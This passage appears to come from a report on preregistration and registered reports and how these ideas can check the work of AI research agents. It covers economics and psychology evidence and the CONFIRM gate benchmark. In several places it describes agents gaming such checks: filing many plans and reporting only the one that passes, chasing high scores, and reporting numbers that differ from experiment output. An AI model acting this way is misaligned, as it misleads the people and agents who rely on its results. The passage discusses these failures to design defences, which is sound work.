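Urgency may make it harder for researchers to keep to their registered plans. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found changes to the original primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries from early in the pandemic. The publications justified eight of them.

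### Economics: registration with and without a plan

Economists made registration and planning separate steps, so researchers can compare registered studies with and without a plan, which they cannot do in medicine. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry where researchers must fill in a few basic fields and may attach a detailed analysis plan. About half leave the plan out. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals, covering 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

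They looked for test statistics bunched just above the threshold for statistical significance. The test statistic, *z*, is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. A result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With a standard error of 2 points, an effect of 4 points gives a *z* of 2.0 and is significant, while an effect of 3.8 points gives 1.9 and is not.

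Results just above and just below the threshold for statistical significance provide almost equally strong evidence. Across thousands of honest tests, results just above the threshold should therefore be about as common as results just below it, or slightly less common, because large values of *z* are generally rarer than small ones. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it passes, some results that would have fallen just below the threshold will appear just above it.

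A *caliper test* counts the results in narrow bands of equal width on each side of the significance threshold. Brodeur and colleagues took the 3,870 statistics with absolute values between 1.46 and 2.46 and compared the share above 1.96 between groups of articles, adjusting for the journal, the year and the authors' characteristics. They repeated the comparison with narrower bands. The test can't distinguish authors p-hacking from journals rejecting near misses, and it can't detect p-hacking that carries a result well past the threshold.

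Preregistration alone made no detectable difference. The share of results just above the significance threshold was about 2 percentage points lower in preregistered studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among preregistered studies, the share was about 10 percentage points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. A second method, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than insignificant ones, supports the same conclusion.

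| Articles | Number | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered, no analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered, with analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

This finding does not prove that detailed plans work, though it is often cited as proof. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned the comparison and call it exploratory. The 10-point difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. The caliper test also showed no significant difference between studies with a plan and studies with no registration at all. Part of the gap may therefore come from something unusual about the 39 studies that registered without a plan, such as researchers wanting the credential without being bound by a plan. The researchers who chose to write a plan may also have been more careful to begin with, in which case requiring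 everyone to write one would help less.

There was also little p-hacking to remove. In an earlier study, Brodeur and two co-authors estimated a publication advantage of 4.72 times for studies using instrumental variables, a method for estimating causes without an experiment. Plans might achieve more in such observational research, where the analyst has more choices.

A plan can be too vague to constrain researchers. Some registrations listed "health outcomes" rather than a specific measure such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. The caliper tests gave only weak and inconsistent signs of more bunching where the registration was vague. The case against vague plans therefore rests mainly on logic, since nobody can tell whether a paper departed from a plan to study "health outcomes".

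Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if it was registered before the trial's end date, even if the trial had already begun. Only 29 of the 314 articles would have qualified if registration had to come before the start. From January 2018 the AEA's journals required a registry number for every field experiment, yet only 35% of the test statistics in those journals came from preregistered articles. Some of the papers may predate the rule, and researchers could also satisfy it by registering after the trial had ended.

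### Psychology: plans that authors depart from

In psychology, "preregistration" usually refers to an analysis plan. Psychologists adopted it after Simmons and colleagues showed in a 2011 simulation how much ordinary research choices can raise the false positive rate. The simulated researcher could switch between two outcome measures, add participants, include gender in the analysis, or drop or combine experimental conditions. Using these options together raised the rate from 5% to over 60%.

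Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without saying so. According to Maziarz's review, van den Akker and colleagues found in 2023 that about half of preregistered psychology studies omitted at least one hypothesis in their plans. A later comparison of 300 papers with their preregistrations found that the plans often lacked methodological detail and that the papers often departed from them without disclosing it. Claesen and colleagues found that only one of 27 early preregistered studies disclosed every departure.

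Daniel Lakens, a methodologist who defends preregistration, argues that some departures from the plan make a conclusion more valid, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Other departures happen because nobody noticed there was a choice to make. Van Drimmelen and colleagues observed medical researchers running a preregistered trial in the Netherlands and found that they made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have registered those decisions in advance. Readers can judge a departure only if the author discloses it, and psychologists have mostly not disclosed theirs.

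### Hacking the plan itself

Maziarz argues that preregistration would not be enough even if every plan fixed every decision and every researcher followed it. Results would still depend on the design and analysis, and many choices are defensible. Journals reward results that differ from what is already in print, so researchers have a reason to preregister whichever defensible design is most likely to give them a publishable answer, a practice Maziarz calls *pre-hacking*.

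For example, a company testing a drug with noticeable side effects can compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that mimics those effects. With the sugar pill, patients can guess which treatment they are on, and their expectations may inflate the apparent benefit. The company can preregister the sugar-pill comparison, follow the plan exactly and report a larger effect.

The same thing can happen across a field without anyone scheming. If many teams test the same treatment, a registry that lists all their plans makes it possible to correct for multiple testing. Maziarz replies that the teams will also vary their designs, and that these differences change results by more than chance alone would, so counting the tests won't fully correct the error.

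This is a good argument against expecting preregistration to end the replication crisis, but a weaker one against using it to check a single claim. If a treatment does nothing under the registered design, and the researcher has not already seen the data, one planned test still has only a 5% chance of passing. The sugar-pill trial is a different kind of mistake, because its effect is real under that design and would probably appear again in a repeat, but does not mean what the company says.

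Lakens had already offered a more modest defence in 2019. He argued that preregistration lets other people judge how *severe* a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose the claim as false if it was false. A single planned test at the 5% level is fairly severe, since a false claim would fail it 95% of the time. If a researcher tried 15 independent analyses and reported the best, a false claim would fail only about 46% of the time. The published result may look identical in both cases, but a reader can tell them apart by checking the plan. The plan also shows that the company chose a sugar pill, so a critic can object to that choice.

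Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, replies that researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways, and that a plan helps readers judge how severely a hypothesis was tested only if departures are not allowed. The second point is stronger, because once an author may depart from the plan after seeing the data, readers cannot know how many other departures the author would have made if the results had been different. Disclosing the departures reduces this problem but does not remove it.

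### What carries over to a gate for agents

Experience with preregistration in human science supports three conditions for a shared store that uses it. The plan has to be specific enough that departures from it can be identified, the store has to receive it before the results exist, and the plan has to be compared with the report before the result is labelled "established". Human institutions have rarely enforced all three. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that economics journals check compliance as some now check data and code, but they acknowledge that this would take up reviewers' time.

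This checking can take much less work when agents do the research. Goldacre and colleagues spent between one and seven hours on each trial, because people had to find every outcome in a prose report and match it to a prose plan. They acknowledged two coding errors among 756 discrepancies, and in both cases the paper had described an outcome in very different words from the plan. A store can avoid the matching problem by requiring plans and reports in a fixed format, with an identifier for each item. Ordinary software can then find anything missing, added or switched by comparing two lists, with very little computation. CONFIRM, a system that freezes a plan and runs five automatic checks, takes this approach. Using a language model to compare two prose documents would be easier to introduce, but it would produce some false alarms, as Luo and colleagues found with their auditor.

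The store can also have stricter rules than a medical journal about departures from a plan. A hospital that finds a flaw in its plan after four years can't simply run the trial again. An agent whose planned test turns out to be unsuitable can post the result as exploratory, file a corrected plan and test the claim on new data, often for a few dollars. The store could therefore withhold the "established" label after any departure until the claim passes such a test. That would meet Rubin's condition, and the software would not have to evaluate whether the agent had a good reason.

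However, low costs make pre-hacking easier, because an agent can file 50 plans for slightly different versions of a study and report only the one that passes. The store should therefore publish every plan when it arrives, keep the ones that never lead to a report, and require stronger evidence for a claim as plans for it accumulate. An agent could still avoid some of this extra requirement by rewording the claim, since it is hard to detect with software that two differently worded claims are the same.

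Comparing a report with its registered plan cannot reveal a bad design. In machine learning, the equivalent of the sugar pill is a weak baseline. An agent can register a comparison between its carefully tuned method and an untuned rival, follow the plan exactly and pass the check. Someone has to object to the baseline, preferably before the experiment runs, and registered reports include a review at that stage.

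## Registered reports: review before the results exist

Preregistration commits only the authors. The journal can still reject the paper because the result is negative or dull, so the authors still have a reason to look for a positive one. A registered report also commits the journal, and reviewers read the plan while the authors can still change the study.

### The two stages

Chambers and Tzavella (2022) describe the procedure in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*. At Stage 1 the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with pilot data if they have any. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. Under TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, they also assess the plausibility of the hypotheses and, where appropriate, the statistical power. If the revised plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal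 gives *in-principle acceptance*, a commitment to publish the finished paper whether or not the data support the hypotheses. The authors must keep to the plan and draw only conclusions that the evidence supports.

The authors then run the study and submit the results and discussion at Stage 2. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions are justified. They may not reopen the theory, hypotheses or methods, and the editor may not reject the paper over a new doubt about them. The drawback of this rule is that reviewers sometimes notice a real flaw late. But people tend to look harder for flaws in results they dislike, so without the rule, reviewers and editors could again select papers by their results. Authors may add unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory.

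If the sugar-pill trial were a registered report, reviewers could insist on a better placebo before the first patient enrolled. With preregistration alone, critics may not object to the comparison until the trial is over.

The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published papers this way from 1976 to 1992, but few other scientists noticed. Three psychology journals, including *Cortex*, introduced the modern format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals offer it. According to *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*, *Cortex* rejects about 90% of regular articles but only 10% of registered reports at Stage 1 and none at Stage 2, so Stage 1 review there probably does more to improve plans than to reject them.

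### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with 152 standard papers, checking whether the data in each paper supported its first hypothesis. They found the standard papers by searching 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". Two later studies made similar comparisons.

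| Study | Registered reports | Standard papers | Hypotheses supported, registered reports | Hypotheses supported, standard papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 71 | 152 | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, all hypotheses | 170 | 340 | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 10 | 59 | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 10 | 59 | 54% | 79% |

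O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched papers much more closely than Scheel and colleagues had, comparing each registered report with two papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. The gap was 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. It may have been smaller because of the matching, or because O'Mahony averaged over all the hypotheses in a paper and counted partial support.

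*Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison. It covers sport and exercise science, is itself a registered report, and found only ten registered reports to study. Chance could easily explain the difference in positive rates for first hypotheses, since a two-sided test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.19 (the published figure of 0.095 matches a one-sided test). The difference across all hypotheses is clearer, although the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports come from the same ten papers and so are not independent.

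None of these studies shows that the format caused the difference. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are sure of publication may choose riskier hypotheses, and that the format may attract authors who were already careful. A lower share of positive results also does not prove that the results are more accurate, because a badly run study can easily miss a real effect.

But riskier hypotheses can't explain the 96%. Even if researchers tested only true hypotheses, with 80% power they would get positive results 80% of the time. Reaching 96% without selection would take almost perfect power and almost no false hypotheses, which is hard to believe of a field where only 36% of the repeats in the 2015 replication project were significant. The 44% is what researchers would get with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate if about half their hypotheses were true.

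Some evidence suggests that the journal's commitment to publish has an effect beyond that of the plan alone. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, found only one study that examined preregistration separately from registered reports. In that study, preregistered papers and other papers differed by one percentage point in their balance of positive and null results.

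### Better ratings, with some gaps

For the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Each rater read one registered report and one matched paper in random order. They scored the question and methods on eight criteria before reading the results, then seven more criteria after reading them and four for the paper as a whole. Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The advantage was large for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but slight for novelty.

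Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which helps to rule out the explanation that more careful researchers choose the format. But studies were not randomly assigned to the format, so those authors may have saved their best-planned projects for it. The ratings also measure experts' opinions of the papers, not whether the findings would replicate.

Human review at Stage 1 also misses things that a shared store would need to catch. O'Mahony expected hypotheses to be easier to identify in registered reports than in other articles, but readers could clearly identify almost the same share in both (69% and 68%). Chambers and Tzavella cite a check of 35 registered reports with open data and code, in which rerunning the code reproduced the results of only 57%. That is better than the 31% an earlier study found for regular articles, but still poor. The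 Transmitter's *Reexamining registered reports* describes a review of brain-recording studies in which only 15 of 92 papers, some preregistered and some registered reports, fully followed their plans.

A randomised trial would help settle whether the format causes these improvements. The US National Science Foundation awarded a grant for one, listed in HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*. The grant is now funding a pilot trial of a narrower policy, in which journals accept a paper in principle once they approve the authors' plan for revising it. By the end of May 2025, according to Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, of which only five had reached a final decision.

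### The machine learning workshops

Machine learning researchers tried the format for a different reason. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, argues that reviewers reward papers for beating the best score on a benchmark, so researchers leave out their failures and other groups waste time repeating them. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers ran workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 in which reviewers accepted proposals before researchers ran the experiments.

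According to the 2021 workshop's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, learned the decision on 22 October and had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper with results. At the second stage, reviewers checked that the authors had tried in good faith to carry out the experiments.

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 papers from the first workshop. The organisers of the second accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021) lists only three finished papers. The researchers behind the other seven proposals may have run out of time, published elsewhere or been disappointed by their results. In-principle acceptance stops a journal from rejecting a negative result, but researchers can still choose not to submit it.

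The format did not spread from there. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, saw no sign that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had changed how the field worked. For a 2021 column in the interactive magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Odd Erik Gundersen checked the top 20 AI journals. None offered the format, although 18 encouraged authors to share code and data.

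Gundersen argues that AI research needs registered reports. Most of the research is experimental, including 81% of the papers he and a co-author had classified from top AI conferences, and other researchers had failed to reproduce many recent results on recommender systems. He finds no case against the format, but the limits he lists partly explain why AI research lacks it. Most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review a year, and authors want to publish a new idea before somebody else does. Neither limit need apply to a shared store for agents, which can take proposals at any time and use timestamps to show who had an idea first.

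### Granting compute before the work

In an agent system, the reviewers can control the resources for an experiment as well as its publication. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) built such a system in *A Society of Researchers*. Its basic unit is the "principal investigator", a persistent agent with its own research approach and record. A human "mayor" issues a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. Each investigator in the labs that receive the call can propose a method and a budget, or file an argument against doing the work.

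Three AI judges with different instructions then score each proposal independently. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive compute, and each winning investigator directs about a hundred agents to do the work.

Asaria and colleagues have run this system on research into language model training. Labs filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens won grants. One question was whether "growing" a model from a smaller trained one saves compute when the small model's training is included. A lab that had not taken part in the early work proposed to test this by rebuilding the whole pipeline. It won the grant before anyone knew the answer, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs tested the claim without exchanging messages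 and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. If a store labelled every accepted result "established", the 30% figure would have received that label too early.

The labs also reported failures. One found that widening a model late in training left it unusable, and another found that its own numerical prediction was wrong. These examples are encouraging, but without a comparison group they don't show that the funding system made agents more honest. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the system with unorganised agents or a central planner given the same compute, or tested whether the judges' scores predict the quality of the finished work.

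The system also lacks parts of a registered report. Asaria and colleagues describe no step that compares a finished report with its proposal. Judges and applicants never exchange messages, to prevent collusion, so applicants lose one of the main benefits of Stage 1, the chance to improve a plan in response to a review.

In a version with those parts restored, an agent that believes a prompting technique adds three points of accuracy might propose to test it against the baseline on two sets of 500 questions. The reviewer asks the agent to use larger sets, because a test that small would probably miss the gain, and to tune the baseline as carefully as the new technique. Once the reviewer accepts the revised plan, the system freezes the code, data and decision rule, and releases compute for that run. The system, not the agent, then posts the output to the store, so a disappointing result can't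 go missing as it could after the NeurIPS workshop.

The store would accept the result either way but label it according to the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, publishing the failures as well would add 875 negative results, of which 855 (98%) are correct. These could save other agents from repeating the failed tests. The share of positive results that are true would not change. But if 20 laboratories test the same useless idea and one gets a positive result, readers will also see the 19 failures.

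Controlling an agent's compute does not guarantee that it planned the study before seeing any results. Søgaard and colleagues object that researchers can explore before they register and then propose only what worked. An agent could do this with any study small enough to run on its ordinary compute allowance. The final test therefore needs data that the agent has not already used.

The rule against reopening the method also needs to change for a store. A journal can publish a registered report with a flaw that a reviewer noticed late and leave readers to judge it, but other agents may build on a result labeled "established" without checking it. If someone finds errors in the answer key after the run, the store should suspend the label and require a new test. It should do this for both positive and negative results, because correcting only unwelcome results would bring back selection by outcome.

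### Agents without careers

In-principle acceptance works for human authors partly because it removes a career incentive to find positive results. Agents have no careers, but their training and prompts can create a similar pressure. An agent trained to get high scores may keep searching for a high score even if the store has promised to accept a low one. The instruction that reversed Claude Code's verdicts in the many-analyst experiment involved no journal or career, and a promise from the store would not have cancelled it.

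The people who train and prompt the agents would therefore have to reward a properly completed test the same whatever its result. Asaria and colleagues try to do this by giving investigators the purpose of advancing their field instead of a target. They asked one group to find tighter bounds on a number in combinatorics, with a proof simple enough to check by hand. Only computer searches have bounded this number so far. The group found no such proof and said so instead of inventing one, though this is a single case.

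In Asaria and colleagues' system, a lab also loses no compute for a negative result, because the grant depends on the proposal. But an investigator's reputation depends on the success of its projects, and Asaria and colleagues have not settled whether a well-run negative result counts as a success. If it doesn't, and the judges can see reputations, investigators with positive results will win more grants, which will restore the incentive to get positive results.

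Equal rewards create a risk, because careless work often produces a negative result. Code that never applies the new technique will show no difference from the baseline, and the store is committed to accepting that result. To catch such errors, reviewers can require a *positive control*, an effect the experiment should find if it is working. In the prompting example, the agent could include a technique known to raise accuracy by a wide margin. If the run doesn't show that effect either, the store should record the experiment as failed, not as evidence against the new technique.

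### When review is worth the cost

The effort of writing proposals limits how many a human scientist submits. Agents face no such limit, and one small call from Asaria and colleagues drew nearly a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, capping the number per lab or screening proposals before full review, but have not settled on any of these.

The average AgentRxiv paper cost $3 to produce, and careful review of such a study could easily cost more than the study itself. *Results-blind review*, which at least 13 journals offer, may suit cheap studies better. The authors complete the study first, but reviewers see only the question and method when they decide whether to accept it. With human authors, this does nothing to prevent p-hacking, and it happens too late to improve the design. For agents, a store could prevent p-hacking by having software freeze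 the plan before the run, and an agent could correct a poor design and rerun the study for another $3. Full review in advance makes more sense for an expensive training run, or for a claim that many other agents will rely on.

Advance review also works poorly when each result determines the next experiment. AgentRxiv's laboratories developed their best technique over 40 papers, and reviewing every step would have slowed them down with little benefit. Gundersen would limit registered reports to experiments that test a hypothesis, and a store could do the same by letting agents explore freely and reviewing only the final claim. If the next steps are predictable, one plan can cover several of them. For example, it could include a test on a large model that runs only if the technique works on a small one.

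The hardest problem may be finding a reviewer that notices what the author missed. If both run on the same model, both may overlook an untuned baseline, and the plan will pass with that flaw. Giving the reviewers different personas doesn't guarantee independence. Asaria and colleagues liken a uniform panel to one drawn from a single school, and regard their own small panel as a minimum. On average, their method and value judges scored proposals within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge scored about 12 points lower. These averages don't show whether the judges catch different mistakes. A more useful test would be to plant known flaws in proposals and count how many each judge finds, as Luo and colleagues did with finished projects.

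Reviewers should be wary of rejecting a proposal because they expect the hypothesis to be false. The SCORE replication project tested three automated methods for predicting which claims would replicate, and none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. Low power and a weak baseline are better reasons to send a plan back. Software can calculate the power and check that the code runs, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the comparison is fair and the question is worth the compute.

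## CONFIRM: a frozen plan and five automatic checks

Reviewing a plan takes judgement, but software can check some of the things reviewers look for. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that analyse brain scans. A language model writes the plan and fixed code carries it out. Five automatic checks determine whether the agent may report the result as supported, and the language model has no part in that decision.

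Brain imaging is a difficult field in which to try this because the analyst has so many choices. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* that when 70 teams analysed the same brain-scan dataset, no two used the same workflow.

### From a question to a frozen plan

One of Wei and colleagues' examples is the claim that the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The agent turns this claim into a machine-readable plan with these entries:

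- **Effect:** hippocampal volume is lower in people with dementia than in cognitively normal people.
- **Data:** one Alzheimer's imaging dataset, ADNI, for the first test and another, OASIS3, for the replication.
- **Covariates** (variables the analysis adjusts for): age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner.
- **Number of tests:** one.
- **Pass criteria:** a threshold for each of the five checks.

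Software checks that the plan has every required field and then computes its *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters the plan. The program reads the outcome data, here the hippocampal volumes, only after these steps. From that point, the agent cannot swap the outcome, drop a covariate or loosen a threshold.

Fixed scripts fit the statistical models and write the results to a record. The language model receives the record only to draft a summary, and another program discards any number in the draft that does not match the record. A check like this would have caught papers on AgentRxiv whose numbers differed from the experiment's output.

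A hash proves that the plan has not changed, but not that the author wrote it before seeing the data. When CONFIRM runs the whole analysis, it controls the order of these steps. When it audits another agent's finished work, it has to rely on a timestamp from before the results. Neither arrangement removes what a language model learned in training, so a model that has read papers about ADNI may propose a hypothesis because they reported that it held in that dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, Brain Researcher, has this problem with public brain data.

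### The five checks

**Search history and multiplicity.** CONFIRM corrects for the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, the tests logged while the agent was choosing its claim, and the tests the code actually ran. Suppose the agent logged tests of 12 brain regions before choosing the hippocampus, declared one test in its plan, and ran eight tests in the final code. The largest count is 12, so the result must reach *p* ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A *p*-value of 0.01 would therefore fail, although it would have passed if only the declared test counted.

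Taking the largest count avoids counting the same test twice. But it is too lenient if the counts cover different tests, since the 12 logged regions and eight fitted ones could be 20 separate tests. A claim also fails if nobody knows how the agent selected it, so keeping no log gives the agent no advantage. But a claim with an incomplete log can still pass. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a stronger result by Zhao and colleagues that a log written only by the audited party cannot show that nothing is missing.

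**Measured confounds.** A *confound* is a difference between the groups, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. If most of the dementia patients were scanned at one hospital and most of the healthy people at another, a difference between scanners could look like shrinkage. CONFIRM fails the claim if site, scanner, magnetic field strength or processing software is associated with the diagnosis and the plan does not adjust for it. The hippocampus plan adjusts for site and scanner, but the claim would still fail if the two groups' scans were processed with different versions of the software.

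**Power.** The design must have at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, by default a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups. A simple two-group comparison needs about 175 people per group to meet this requirement.

**Stability.** The code repeats the analysis in 24 versions, covering every combination of including or omitting head size, including or omitting site, three ways of treating outliers and two kinds of regression. At least 60% of the versions (15 of 24) must show the effect in the planned direction at the corrected threshold.

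**Replication.** The effect must also appear in the second dataset under the same model, in the same direction and with *p* below 0.05. The two datasets have no participants in common.

The rules differ somewhat for claims about patterns across many brain regions. If the hippocampus claim passes all five checks, CONFIRM labels it "confirmed". Otherwise CONFIRM labels it "under-powered", "non-replicated" or, if it fails on multiplicity, confounds or stability, "fragile".

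### What happens to a withheld claim

Wei and colleagues describe one claim that failed and was then repaired. The claim was that among healthy people in OASIS3, older age goes with larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The measurements came from four versions of the processing software, and the version used was associated with participants' age. CONFIRM labelled the claim "fragile" because the plan did not adjust for software version.

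The system then showed the language model which check had failed and which parts of the plan it had to keep. The model proposed three revisions, all of which added the software version. CONFIRM rejected one before running it because it also restricted the sample to people aged 65 or older, a subgroup the rules did not allow. The other two passed every check, then passed again on data the search had not used, where the original claim failed.

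An agent could use feedback like this to pass the checks without finding anything real, so CONFIRM counts every revision as another test when it corrects for multiple testing. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 three rounds to revise 215 withheld claims. It produced 70 revisions that passed every check when it was given the diagnosis, and 49 when it was told only that the claim had failed. Of the revisions they tested on unused data, 17% of those made with the diagnosis held up, compared with 7% of those made without it. Most repaired claims failed even with the diagnosis, which justifies CONFIRM's rule that a repaired claim counts as exploratory until it passes on new data.

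### Levels of admission

CONFIRM offers three standards, and the researcher must pick one before seeing the results.

| Standard | Checks required | What a passing claim may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Multiplicity, confounds | Support in the first dataset |
| Replicate | Multiplicity, confounds, replication | Replicated support |
| Full | All five | Confirmed |

These would work well as levels of admission to a shared store. An agent looking for ideas could search all claims that passed Screen, and one about to spend a large budget could limit itself to claims that passed Full. CONFIRM keeps the outcome of every check, so a reader can apply a stricter standard later without rerunning the analysis.

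A store could also add labels from other systems. Brain Researcher, which also seals its plans with a hash, gives each claim one of six states, including "qualified" for claims that hold only under stated conditions. One claim about brain connectivity in schizophrenia held in 12 of 24 comparisons. It held in every comparison that used either of two connectivity measures, and in none that used either of two others. The claim would fail a 60% rule, but if it were labelled "qualified" with its conditions attached, the next agent could see which measures the finding depends on.

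*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) makes a different distinction, between "refuted" and "underpowered". If a study had little chance of finding the effect, its negative result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Without separate labels, agents might abandon an idea that nobody has properly tested.

### Testing the gate on 489 claims

To test CONFIRM, Wei and colleagues assembled 489 claims with fixed plans and data. Of these, 150 were *controls*, claims with a deliberate flaw that a good gate should reject. In 42 controls the groups came from different sites, in another 42 the researchers picked a significant result from a broad search, and in another 42 they shuffled the diagnoses at random. Another 21 had samples that were too small, and three failed to replicate.

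The researchers compared CONFIRM with four alternatives. The simplest accepts a claim if every dataset shows an effect in the planned direction with *p* below 0.05. Another applies the fixed rule from VERITAS. The other two use GPT-5.5, one as a single judge and the other as a panel in which it plays a biostatistician, a neuroscientist and a methodology expert, who must all approve the claim. The table shows the share of claims each method accepted, including 46 real claims with reference answers from the published literature.

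| Method | Flawed controls (150) | Real claims the literature supports (31) | Real claims it does not support (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 65% | 40% |
| Single model judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Significant in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Panel of three model reviewers | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

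Most worryingly, the single language-model judge accepted nearly all of the 42 site-confounded controls, and the language-model panel accepted about four in five, even though their evidence included how strongly site was associated with diagnosis. Giving the methodology expert a veto was not enough to fix this.

A more specific question might have helped. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sound machine learning experiment and a copy with one planted flaw. Telling the models which type of flaw to look for greatly improved their accuracy on a difficult subset. But once site differences are a known problem, a store can usually check for them in code and avoid the uncertainty of asking a model.

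On real claims, CONFIRM loses its advantage over the simple rule of requiring significance in every dataset. Full CONFIRM accepted 15 of the 31 supported claims and two of the 15 unsupported ones, while the simple rule accepted 16 and two, respectively. Almost all of the flawed controls that the simple rule accepted were site-confounded, so adding only the confound check would have removed nearly all of those errors.

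Wei and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time from Full, using a larger set of 70 real claims.

| Check removed | Flawed controls accepted | Unsupported real claims accepted | Supported real claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11% | 41% |
| Confounds | +24 points | no change | +2 points |
| Replication | +2 points | +26 points | +8 points |
| Power | +1 point | no change | no change |
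| Multiplicity | no change | no change | no change |
| Stability | no change | no change | no change |

The multiplicity and stability checks may still be useful despite the zeros. A version in the stability check counts in the claim's favour only if it reaches the corrected threshold, so a claim that fails on multiplicity will often fail on stability too. If either check is removed, the other can still reject such a claim. Replication also catches many lucky results from a broad search. A store that could run only two checks should probably start with confounds and replication, but dropping the multiplicity correction would be risky where no second dataset exists.

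CONFIRM can also be added to an existing agent. When Wei and colleagues required claims approved by the three-reviewer panel to pass Full as well, the share of flawed controls accepted fell from 23% to zero, and every literature-supported claim the panel had accepted still passed. This is a practical way to introduce a gate because the agent can keep working as before, provided it files its plan in time.

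### Controls built to break the rules

The 0% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Wei and colleagues designed most of the controls to break the rules that CONFIRM enforces. Underpowered controls lack 80% power to detect the reference effect, and the power check rejects exactly those designs. There are only three non-replicating controls, and they fail in the second dataset by the replication check's own definition. The benchmark shows that the software applies its rules correctly and that the alternatives often do not apply them, but it can't show how many claims would pass with flaws that no rule covers.

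The random-label controls are a better test, because shuffling the diagnoses removes any real effect without targeting any particular check. Full accepted none of the 42, but with a sample that small, its true error rate on such claims could still be as high as about 7%.

In Brain Researcher's schizophrenia project, a backup agent made an error that no rule covered. It counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, including results in the opposite direction, which made support look almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. Chen and colleagues then added a check on the direction of results. In a later test, their review layer accepted none of 16 invalid cases, but they had assembled those cases after adding the check. They also caution that the test does not measure how often flawed claims get past review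 in real use.

CONFIRM checks direction, but it tests only four possible confounds. If patients moved more in the scanner, or took a drug that affects brain volume, the claim could still pass all five checks in both datasets.

### Withheld findings and failed repeats

Full withholds 30 of the 51 literature-supported claims in the larger set (59%). Of those 30, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that these effects do not hold in these datasets under a plan fixed in advance. That is accurate, but the effects could still be real. If each dataset gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 64% of real effects will pass in both. The withheld claims are probably a mix of true claims and false positives in the literature.

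The reference answers are also uncertain. Language models assessed the published evidence before experts settled the labels, and under the strictest labelling rule only three real claims counted as unsupported.

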